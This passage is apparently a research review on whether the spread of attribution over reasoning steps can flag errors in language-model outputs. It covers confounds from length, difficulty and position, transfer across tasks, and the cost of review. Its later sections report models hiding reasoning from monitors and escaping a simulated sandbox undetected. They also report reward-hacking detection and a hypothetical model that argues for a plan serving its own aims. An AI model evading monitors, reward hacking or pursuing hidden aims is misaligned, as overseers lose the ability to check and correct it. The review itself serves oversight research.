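The cost of labels depends on how many models someone wants to monitor. One process reward model can monitor dozens of them, while an internal detector has to be trained again for each. That training can take little compute: Ni and colleagues needed four GPU-hours. Their probes also ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the process reward models. A company that runs one model at large scale might therefore prefer an internal detector, if it worked equally well.

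We don't need to calibrate for each model if another model reads the finished text and supplies the attribution scores, as in Noël's tests on proofs. But the scores then describe how the second model connects the steps, which may differ from how the model that wrote the text connected them.

### Recurring steps and falling entropy

*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores steps without training on step labels. The method samples 20 traces for a problem, keeps those with the right final answer, and scores a step by how closely it matches steps in them. Despite its name, it doesn't measure influence. In one version, a step's confidence is its similarity to the closest step in each correct trace, averaged over those traces. If "2 × 4 = 8" has best matches of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1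 in three correct traces, its confidence is 0.2. A second version represents each trace as a graph and trains a network to recognise the parts that correct solutions share.

On PRM800K, the best simple version had an AUROC of 0.818, and the graph version scored 0.656. On competition problems with three other models, the graph version scored only 0.58 to 0.69. It did better at locating errors in questions that combine several facts. In 40 of 50 traces from a DeepSeek model and 30 of 50 from Phi-4, the step with the lowest confidence was the one a person had marked as wrong.

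Unlike attribution, the method works with closed models, but it needs known answers to select the correct traces. When majority voting replaced the known answers, the AUROC on the multi-fact questions fell from 0.647 to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose majority answers were often wrong, but barely changed for Phi-4. With voting, the method can also miss mistakes that the model repeats across samples, as self-consistency does.

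In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ProcessBench to test the simpler idea that a good step should leave the model less uncertain. They measured how much the average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from one step to the next. Across five models and four problem sets, this drop had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53 for telling correct steps from first errors, about the same as guessing.

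Over whole traces, entropy fell further on average in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, as in the study by Grünefeld and colleagues. The shape of attribution over a trace might likewise differ between correct and incorrect solutions but give little help in locating the error. The five models were also processing solutions that other models had generated, so the test may have missed uncertainty in the models that generated them.

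### The missing experiment

ProcessBench has most of the data needed for a direct test, because open models wrote its solutions and people marked the errors. Researchers could run each model on its own solutions and measure how each step's attribution is spread over the earlier steps. They could then score the same steps with GenPRM and a strong general model, and train a classifier on those scores with and without the attribution measures. This would mainly test whether attribution improves the classifier on new problems, especially for wrong steps that the text-based detectors miss.

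One practical obstacle is that Zheng and colleagues changed the line breaks in the solutions to make step sizes consistent, so the text is no longer exactly what the models wrote. Another is that the 3,400 solutions come from 12 models, an average of fewer than 300 each, which is enough to detect a large gain but not a gain of two or three points. A larger test would need new traces, ideally including planning problems whose steps a program can check, since internal signals had their clearest advantage outside mathematics.

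## Is the signal more than length, difficulty and position?

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones and to come from harder questions. Either difference can change attribution shape, even if the model uses its earlier steps in the same way. No published study appears to have shown that the spread of attribution over steps still predicts errors among traces of similar length on the same question. Among other signals, a confidence score for filtering traces lost all its value after a correction for length, while some activation-based scores kept much of theirs.

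### How length changes the shape

Attribution shares add up to one, so a longer trace leaves less for each step. If influence spreads evenly over *N* earlier tokens, a step of *m* tokens has a share of *m*/*N*. A 100-token step has 10% of the influence in a 1,000-token trace and 5% in a 2,000-token one, although the model behaves the same in both. If wrong traces are twice as long as correct ones, their early steps will look neglected simply because of the extra length.

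Evenly spread influence would also halve the last step's share, so it can't explain why that share is higher in wrong traces. But models often give more weight to recent text. Suppose half of the influence always goes to the last 100 tokens and the rest spreads evenly over the earlier tokens. With steps of 100 tokens, the shape changes as follows.

| | 1,000-token trace | 2,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|
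| Share of each early step | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Last-step share | 50% | 50% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Slope | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The longer trace has lower entropy, which makes it look more concentrated, but also a lower slope, which makes it look less concentrated. A detector based on entropy and one based on slope could therefore disagree about which trace is suspect when the traces differ only in length.

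Xu and colleagues' maps have a similar problem, because they average influence over pairs of tokens. If influence were spread evenly, a token near the end would receive 0.001 of its total from each earlier token in the shorter trace and 0.0005 in the longer one. Length could therefore produce some of the weak links to the question and early steps that Xu and colleagues found in wrong traces. It would not produce the summary's stronger influence on itself, because that influence should also fall in a longer trace. A shorter summary could raise it, however. They allowed for length in StepFlow, where the minimum share of attention guaranteed to earlier context depends on that context's length, but their formulas for the maps contain no such adjustment.

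Right and wrong answers often differ greatly in length. On competition problems, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000, for both models tested. Length alone can detect wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 in Althoubi's tests. In *LCoT-GV* (2026), which builds graphs of written steps, a length-only baseline was 58% to 82% accurate on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

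### A confidence score that measured length

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) gives the clearest warning. It studies DeepConf, a method for removing bad traces before a vote. DeepConf averages the model's confidence over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average. The study used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to sample 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems. It excluded traces that hit the token limit before reaching an answer, since those would be easy to detect.

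Mallappa calculated AUROC separately for each problem that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged the results. To control for length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from its scores and log lengths, fitted a straight line predicting score from log length, and calculated AUROC from the residuals.

| Score | MATH-500 (31 problems) | GSM8K (96 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
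| Length, with longer traces more suspect | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

DeepConf's score tends to fall as a trace gets longer because it is the lowest average confidence over any stretch of the trace. Confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to drift low. Mallappa found that within single MATH-500 traces, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the part studied grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift but keeps the values.

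An attribution detector that uses an extreme value, such as the largest influence of any step, could have the same problem.

Mallappa found one signal that length didn't fully explain. Confidence fluctuated more from token to token in wrong traces. After correction for length, this fluctuation had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both problem sets, and combining it with length worked no better than using length alone.

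The study covers one small model, and 31 problems leave a wide margin of error. DeepConf reported gains with much larger models on harder problems, and Mallappa doesn't claim that it fails there. But the result shows that a score can look useful, even on traces of the same problem, and still add no information beyond the number of tokens.

### Matching traces by length

Results from larger models are more encouraging. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. These ratios pool the three models, so they may partly reflect differences between models.

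Braun and colleagues calculated their own score, U-Lens, by measuring how closely the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning matches directions associated with words for doubt, then multiplying this by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. To control for length, they sorted the answers to each benchmark into ten groups by number of tokens, calculated AUROC within each group, and averaged the results.

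| Score | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR (disturbs the model's weights and measures the effect) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Self-certainty | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| DeepConf (average version) | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

TokUR was the best rival before the correction, but it then fell below several cheaper scores. U-Lens lost very little.

DeepConf also did much better here than in Mallappa's study, perhaps because Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions. Two traces of the same length can come from an easy question and a hard one, and some of the remaining 0.66 may reflect that difference in difficulty. The same applies to U-Lens. Braun and colleagues also averaged confidence over the whole trace instead of taking the lowest stretch, but this is a less likely reason for DeepConf's better result, because average confidence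 also fell to chance in Mallappa's test.

Braun and colleagues also lengthened traces on purpose. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?", without any reasoning. They then inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) as the reasoning, checked that the model would still give the same answer, and kept that answer. Any change in a score must therefore come from the inserted text.

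Scores that sum uncertainty over tokens, such as TokUR, rose as the count got longer. Averaged scores, such as entropy and self-certainty, moved towards their values for the count alone. The part of U-Lens taken from a single point at the end of the reasoning changed modestly and then levelled off.

The same experiment would work for attribution. A researcher could insert neutral text, such as counting, into a trace, check that the answer stays the same, and measure how much last-step share or entropy changes. Counting is a crude substitute for extra reasoning, but a detector that flags a correct trace because of the added counting would be unreliable.

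Length can also be a symptom of failure. A model that has lost an earlier result may write more to recover it, and in that case correcting for length removes some real evidence. A detector's AUROC before the correction measures how well it flags errors, and recomputing it afterwards shows how much the detector adds to a token count.

### Hard questions or failed reasoning?

Comparing right and wrong traces of the same question shows whether a detector does more than recognise hard questions. Yuan and colleagues' probe seems to have mostly recognised hard questions.

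*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Before the model had stated an answer, a probe on its activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683. Six features of the question, combined with log-probabilities, reached 0.681, so the probe might have been detecting only difficulty.

A comparison of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question suggested that the signal is more than question difficulty. The probe had an AUROC of 0.740 (95% confidence interval 0.636 to 0.831), while the question features and log-probabilities identified the right answer in only 52% of pairs. However, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer committed to a result first and in 52% of the others, so it may have detected early commitment more than bad reasoning.

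Same-question comparisons need many samples, because a question is useful only if the model answers it correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. With 16 traces per problem, Mallappa found both correct and incorrect answers for only 31 of 200 MATH-500 problems and 96 of 300 GSM8K problems. The results also apply only to questions near the limit of what the model can do.

When a detector scores single steps, comparing steps from the same question does not fully control for difficulty, because some steps are harder than others. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) therefore sorts steps by complexity. At every level of complexity, activations changed more between the middle and late layers in steps with a factual error than in steps without one. Nobody seems to have tested attribution over steps this way.

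### When the last step is usually the answer

A detector may also have to identify which step went wrong, and the position of that step can be easy to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests this on AI agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task. In the main tests, the agents served simulated airline and retail customers. The paper compares detectors with three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, regardless of what the agent did.

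For three groups of failed runs by Llama agents, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A method based on the agent's activations was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time.

The simple rule did well because most failures in the benchmark have no single action that caused them. The agent just stopped before the task was done, and the benchmark labels the point where it gave up, usually at the end, as the faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of them (11%). On failures with a confirmed step, the simple rules did little better than chance.

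Labels that usually place the error in the last step would make attribution look better at finding errors than it is. Ferrao and colleagues found that the step before the answer often has the highest attribution score in both right and wrong traces. A detector that picks the highest-scoring step would therefore often pick the last one, and could score very well without detecting any errors.

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the *positional lift*, which is the detector's accuracy minus the best fixed rule's accuracy. If a detector is right 53% of the time and the rule 88%, the lift is −35 points. They choose the rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half to keep the comparison fair.

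ProcessBench is a much safer test by this standard, because its first errors are spread out and fixed rules do little better than chance. Methods clearly beat fixed rules in six of the 30 comparisons between them, after correction for the number of tests. All six involved language models judging ProcessBench solutions.

Trimming can also create a position effect. Zhao and colleagues discarded every step after the first wrong one, so the wrong step is always the last one left in a faulty trace. This should have little effect on their AUROC, because most of their correct steps come from traces without errors. But it would make the error trivial to find within a trimmed trace.

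Position can also be confounded with difficulty. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors at early steps carried through to the answer more often than errors at late steps (33.5% versus 22.5%), but concludes that difficulty was the main factor. Among cases with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% for early steps and 30.6% for late ones, and the late cases came mostly from short traces, which were typical of harder tasks. Pooling several tasks could similarly make an effect of difficulty look like an effect of attribution shape.

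How well length predicts failure also differs between tasks. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests of whether a run had failed at all, transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 for airline tasks but 0.456 for retail, where failed runs were slightly shorter. Researchers therefore need to correct for length within each task. The AUROC of the activation-based score fell from 0.787 to 0.679 after correcting for length, which is still well above chance.

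### Labels that give themselves away

Some benchmarks create failures by inserting errors, and the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested for such traces in Who&When Pro, a benchmark of agent runs with one inserted error each. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, so it could not compare one step with another. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, and in 95% of the runs of a second agent. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59% of the errors in the text game.

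The text game had an even simpler clue to the faulty step. The benchmark recorded no reasoning after an inserted error, so the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

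This clue would also affect attribution, because an error has little text to influence when the later steps contain no reasoning. A detector could learn that pattern and fail on ordinary errors, where the model keeps writing.

Performance on inserted errors can also differ greatly from performance on natural ones. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that processed one turn at a time were each right on 82 of the 163 failures in another benchmark, AFTraj. The classifier was right on 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48% and 55%, so their equal totals depended on how many errors of each kind the benchmark contained.

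Xu and Gao point out that the words of a faulty step might state the mistake outright, so the classifier's success does not prove that it detected the insertion. Its success does show that a classifier can score high on such a benchmark without comparing steps, and attribution is supposed to capture that comparison.

### Which controls have the studies passed?

A convincing study of attribution shape would need at least four controls:

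1. Report how well length alone predicts errors, and test the detector on traces of similar length.
2. Compare right and wrong traces of the same question.
3. Compare the detector with rules that see only the number, order or format of the steps, and use errors that the model made without help.
4. Choose all settings on some questions and test them on others.

The table applies these tests to the main studies of reasoning. "None known" means that we know of no such test. The table omits Wei and colleagues because they have not yet compared right and wrong answers.

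| Study | Length | Same question | Layout and authorship | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues, step scores | None known | Not run | None known | Not run |
| Xu and colleagues, step maps | None known | Passed, but only for averages | None known | Not run |
| Wang and colleagues, attention entropy | None known | None known | None known | Not run |
| Aswal and Hudelot, attribution to facts | No signal to explain | No signal to explain | No signal to explain | Failed (AUROC 0.52) |
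| Noël, attention in proofs | Partly passed | Passed when choosing among 16 proofs | Partly passed; the effect more than halved in edited human proofs | Passed, but with disputed labels |
| Zhao and colleagues, attribution graphs | None known | None known | None known | Passed within a task, mostly failed on others |
| Guo and colleagues, attribution graphs | Not run | None known | None known | Passed |
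| Jiang and colleagues, trees of written steps | Passed | None known | None known | Passed |
| Banfi and colleagues, graphs of written steps | Passed | None known | Passed against graph size and density | Passed, but weaker across models |

The studies that handled length best use the written text rather than influence inside the model. Among studies of internal signals, Noël's has the broadest set of controls, but those controls apply to formal proofs.

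Xu and colleagues are probably closest to properly testing attribution over steps. They could use their existing right and wrong traces for the same prompts to calculate a within-question AUROC for their two measures, then repeat the calculation on pairs of similar length.

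## Could it help oversee tasks whose answers cannot be checked?

People now give language models *unverifiable tasks*, for which no reference answer or automatic test exists when someone has to judge the output. Examples include choosing the next experiment to run, deciding whether a company should enter a new market, and writing a forty-page policy report. An attribution detector needs no reference answer while it runs, so people could in principle use it on these tasks, but nobody seems to have shown that it finds errors in them. The nearest tests involve other detectors and long factual texts, and those detectors usually lost accuracy when the type of task changed.

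### What a fluent report can hide

Suppose a model writes a report on whether a furniture company should open a second factory. An early section estimates demand, a later one finds that local employers can't fill their vacancies, and the last recommends going ahead. If the labour shortage had no effect on the recommendation, the report has the same fault as the tennis-ball trace, in which the model calculated the 6 balls but never used that number. A reader could easily miss this, because the last section may still mention the shortage in a polished sentence.

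Attribution might show whether the model ignored the shortage. Someone could delete every mention of the shortage and measure how the probability of recommending the factory changes. If the model had weighed the shortage against demand, that probability should rise. If it stays the same, the shortage probably played no part in the recommendation.

Predicting errors from attribution patterns is most attractive for tasks whose answers cannot be checked, because the overseer doesn't have to know more about the subject than the model does, and the score doesn't depend on how convincing the model's prose is. Process reward models, which judge the text, lose much of their advantage outside mathematics, so a signal from another source would be useful.

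These measures are harder to apply to long reports, though. A recommendation can be worded in many more ways than the number that ends a mathematics trace, and its probability depends partly on the wording. Reports also tend to summarise their findings just before they recommend something. The model can then draw its recommendation from the summary, and the last-step share will be high even if the reasoning is excellent. A share of 0.9, which was suspicious in the tennis-ball problem, might be normal in a report.

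### Do errors look alike in different tasks?

Researchers choose a detector's features, weights and threshold on tasks with known answers. Anyone who then uses it on a strategy memo assumes that errors in strategy leave the same pattern as errors in arithmetic. The results so far give little reason to assume this. Zhao and colleagues' circuit-based detector mostly failed on tasks it had not been trained on, and Noël's spectral signal was much weaker for informal mathematics than for formal proofs.

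The closest test of the assumption concerns factual errors. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained linear probes on about 7,000 short answers to trivia, science, common-sense and yes/no questions. They had three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters describe 500 subjects, including people, cities, books and inventions, in up to 512 tokens each. One language model split the descriptions into single factual claims, and another labelled each claim true or false. The study tested whether the probes could detect the false claims without any training on descriptions.

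Some of the probes used attention. When the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, the lookback ratio, which tracks attention to the prompt, had an average AUROC of 0.824, almost as good as the best activation feature (0.828). On unfamiliar benchmarks, attention and raw activations lost much of their lead over simpler features. On the long descriptions, every kind of probe had modest results, and a feature that worked in one subject area could be close to chance in another. For Gemma and Llama, scores that need no training often matched or beat the probes.

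In the appendix, probes trained on different benchmarks sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders, which matters more for attribution shape than any of these averages. This happened with features that reduce a model's activations to one number, such as how much its internal state varies from layer to layer, because a high number went with errors in one benchmark and with correct answers in another. Last-step share is also a single number, so it could reverse in the same way. Ferrao and colleagues found that slopes were steeper for wrong answers than for correct ones in English, but shallower in Chinese. If both differences are real, a detector calibrated on English would have favoured wrong answers in Chinese.

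The judging model that produced the labels in this test had reference documents for only one of the nine subject areas, so the AUROCs partly measure agreement with its judgements rather than correctness. Srey and colleagues compared samples of its labels with human ones and found high but imperfect agreement. Good labels would be even harder to get for research judgement or strategy.

The direction of transfer also matters. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares probes trained on short trivia answers with probes trained on long texts. On long texts, the short-answer probes trailed by about 0.10 in AUROC, however much short-answer data they had. On short answers, the long-text probes trailed by less than 0.05. An attribution detector for reports would therefore probably work better if calibrated on long, untidy texts whose claims people can check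 than on school mathematics.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its probe predicts errors before the model answers. The probe works best when the possible answers are short and constrained, and less well when the model has to combine facts from a long prompt.

The most encouraging result comes from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), whose detector measures influence directly. It deletes one stretch of the input at a time and records how much less probable the model's own answer becomes, much as AttriCoT does with steps. The strictest version, which uses no competing answer, still had an average AUROC of 0.856 for Mistral and 0.781 for Qwen across four benchmarks. The paper calls this setting open-ended because the model answers in its own words, but the benchmarks include GSM8K, where every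 problem has a known answer. The result shows that influence can reveal errors without a reference answer at the time of use, but not that the same pattern would appear in a market forecast.

### How much reviewing would it save?

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 steps in a model's report are wrong, and a detector's threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors. If the detector also flags 80% of the correct steps, as Zhao and colleagues' detector did on GSM8K, it flags about 800 steps, of which only about 6% are wrong. At ten minutes a step, a reviewer would need about 135 hours to check the flagged steps, compared with 167 hours for the whole report. With a false positive rate of 37%, the figure for arithmetic, about 12% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

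Reviewers with little time may prefer a strict limit on false alarms, even if they miss more errors. The last two rows of the table apply such a limit, using recall figures from a study of safety classifiers. (They illustrate the arithmetic and are not results for reasoning steps.)

| Correct steps flagged | Errors caught | Total flags | Flags that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | about 808 | 6% |
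| 37% | 95% | about 399 | 12% |
| 1% | 40.0% | about 30 | 68% |
| 1% | 13.8% | about 16 | 42% |

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) studied language models as judges. It tested a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model that decided whether texts were safe, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning made the judge more accurate overall, but with false alarms held to 1%, its average recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%.

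The cause seems to be overconfidence. As the judge reasoned, its probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In one case, its estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. A threshold strict enough to exclude such mistakes also excludes many correct detections.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. On a set of questions about COVID-19, another model, QwQ-32B, caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning and 70.6% with it, again with a false alarm rate of 1%.

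Chegini and colleagues did not study attribution, but their result suggests that average accuracy may overstate the usefulness of the obvious alternative to an attribution detector, a language model that reasons about each step. An attribution detector could also have a good AUROC but very low recall when the false-alarm rate must be kept low. The main attribution studies do not appear to report recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the table cannot include that figure for them.

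Unverifiable tasks add a further problem, because nobody knows how many errors there are. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests a probe that looks for claims the supplied documents do not support. At the default threshold, its F1 score was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 on text from two models that made such claims in roughly 10% of their responses. Part of this drop occurs because errors are rarer in that text. The remedy is to reset the threshold for each new setting, which requires checked examples from that setting.

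### Mistakes, deception and bad aims

The *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring AI systems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and from strategies that nobody approved. An overseer may worry about all three. Attribution shape is a candidate signal for mistakes in which a model fails to use its own earlier work, but it has no obvious connection to what the model is trying to achieve.

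The furniture company's model might favour the new factory because the plan would give the model more to manage. It could weigh demand, labour and cost carefully, choose the evidence that best supports the plan, and connect every section to the conclusion. Its attribution would then be spread over many steps, as in a sound argument. Judged by attribution, a competent argument for the wrong goal may even look better than an honest but careless one.

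Attribution might still reveal one kind of dishonesty, in which a model gives reasons that played no part in its choice. Deleting those reasons should change little, so they should get low scores. But redundant reasons and reasons the model could easily reconstruct also get low scores, so a low score would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove deceit.

Detecting bad aims probably needs separate tools. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that the probes detect it. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses internal features as training targets on open-ended tasks. If developers used a reward-hacking detector's score in the same way, models might learn to produce the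 right pattern without behaving any better.

### When less of the reasoning is in the text

Developers commonly monitor one language model by having another read the first model's actions and written reasoning. During AISI's tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible. They conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected.

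The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best result was on problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

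In a separate test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

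These trends strengthen the case for looking inside models in general, but weaken the case for attribution over written steps. If a model can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything, it may do its reasoning outside the steps it does write. Deleting those steps would then have little effect on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Attribution over written steps also cannot score a consideration that the model leaves out of its text. Attribution graphs could in principle show some of this hidden reasoning, but they take far too much computation to run over a long report.

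### Who has access to the internals?

Most attribution scores need token probabilities, attention weights or gradients, so people who see only a model's text output can't compute these scores. Outside evaluators have mostly had only this level of access, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper that urges developers to let independent assessors work inside their companies.

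Two developers have started to do so. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

OpenAI's pilot gives less access than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

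Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month project for six people, and one of its questions is whether anyone could detect reasoning about subverting oversight. By early December, Apollo had said that limits on its access might prevent a definite answer, according to EconoTimes's *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

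Even employee-like access may not be enough for attribution. An assessor may be able to read internal documents and interview staff but not save attention weights, compute gradients or rerun a frontier model hundreds of times with steps deleted. Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire seems the most likely to work with internals, because it has published probes that use activations. For now, developers are best placed to test attribution on their strongest models, while others can test it on models with public weights.

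Outsiders could also run the finished text through an open model and take the signals from that model. *Grounding Probes* does this with activations and reaches an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894, better than prompting the same open model to judge the text. This works because the open model can compare a response with its source documents. A strategy memo may have no such documents, and the open model's attribution may not match that of the model that wrote the text.

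### What could people do with a weak signal?

A detector too weak to certify a report could still be useful for smaller jobs. The least demanding is ordering steps for human review, which needs no threshold. The detector that flags 80% of correct steps in order to catch 95% of errors had an AUROC of about 0.70. It is nearly useless for catching every error, but fairly good at deciding where a reviewer should start. If its scores for correct and incorrect steps follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 most suspect of the 1,000 steps would contain about 14 of the 50 errors, compared with about 5 in 100 steps chosen at random.

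Reviewers may come to treat low-scoring steps as safe, even though 36 of the errors are still among them. They could guard against this by spending part of their time checking randomly chosen steps, which would also let them estimate the error rate.

Asking the model to try again takes no human time, but it can introduce errors. If the model retries every step flagged by the detector with the 37% false positive rate, it will redo about 351 correct steps. Getting 5% of those wrong the second time would add about 18 new errors. The retries help only if the model also fixes more than 18 of the 47 or 48 real errors among the flagged steps, which is far from certain because models often repeat the same mistake. Without a reference answer, nobody can easily tell which attempt is better, and choosing by the detector's score is risky, since Yuan and colleagues' probe did worse than a majority vote.

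Attribution could also be combined with the judgments of a text-based judge and a human reviewer. It would add something only if it were wrong in different cases from the others. In a simple example of combining scores, Chegini and colleagues averaged the judge's scores with and without reasoning on the COVID-19 questions, which raised recall to 79.2%, above either score alone. A new signal may help more with essays than with mathematics, because self-consistency is hard to apply to essays. But the weights in such a combination also have to be chosen somehow, and Althoubi's mixture of six signals gained nothing over plain agreement on unfamiliar benchmarks.

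The most defensible use at present is therefore deciding what a reviewer checks first. False alarms then waste some of the reviewer's time but don't change the model's work.

### Scoring now, checking later

Many answers that cannot be checked today can be checked later. For example, it will be known within months whether a planned experiment replicates, which of two training methods gives the better model, or whether a company meets its sales forecast. Researchers could use such questions to test whether attribution patterns predict errors in realistic judgements, without trusting a language model's labels.

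They would have an open model write several reports on each question, each ending in a definite prediction. They would then score every report with a detector calibrated only on checkable tasks, and publicly commit to all the settings before any outcome is known. Alongside attribution, they would record length, stated confidence and the verdict of a strong text-based judge. Experts in each field would spend a fixed time on each of the same reports and rank them by how likely they were to be wrong, without seeing the scores.

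Once the outcomes were known, the most informative test would compare reports that made different predictions on the same question. This removes differences in difficulty between questions and some of the luck, since every report on a question is judged against the same events. Luck would still matter, because a careless forecast can turn out better than a careful one. With 100 wrong reports and 100 right ones, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.08 even if all the reports were independent. Reports on the same question are not independent, so the test would need hundreds of questions.

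The detector would be worth running if its scores helped experts find more of the errors in the same time, even if it didn't beat the experts on its own. To test this, a second group of experts should review the reports with the scores in view. A third group should get scores based on length alone, because a reviewer who starts with the longest report may do just as well.
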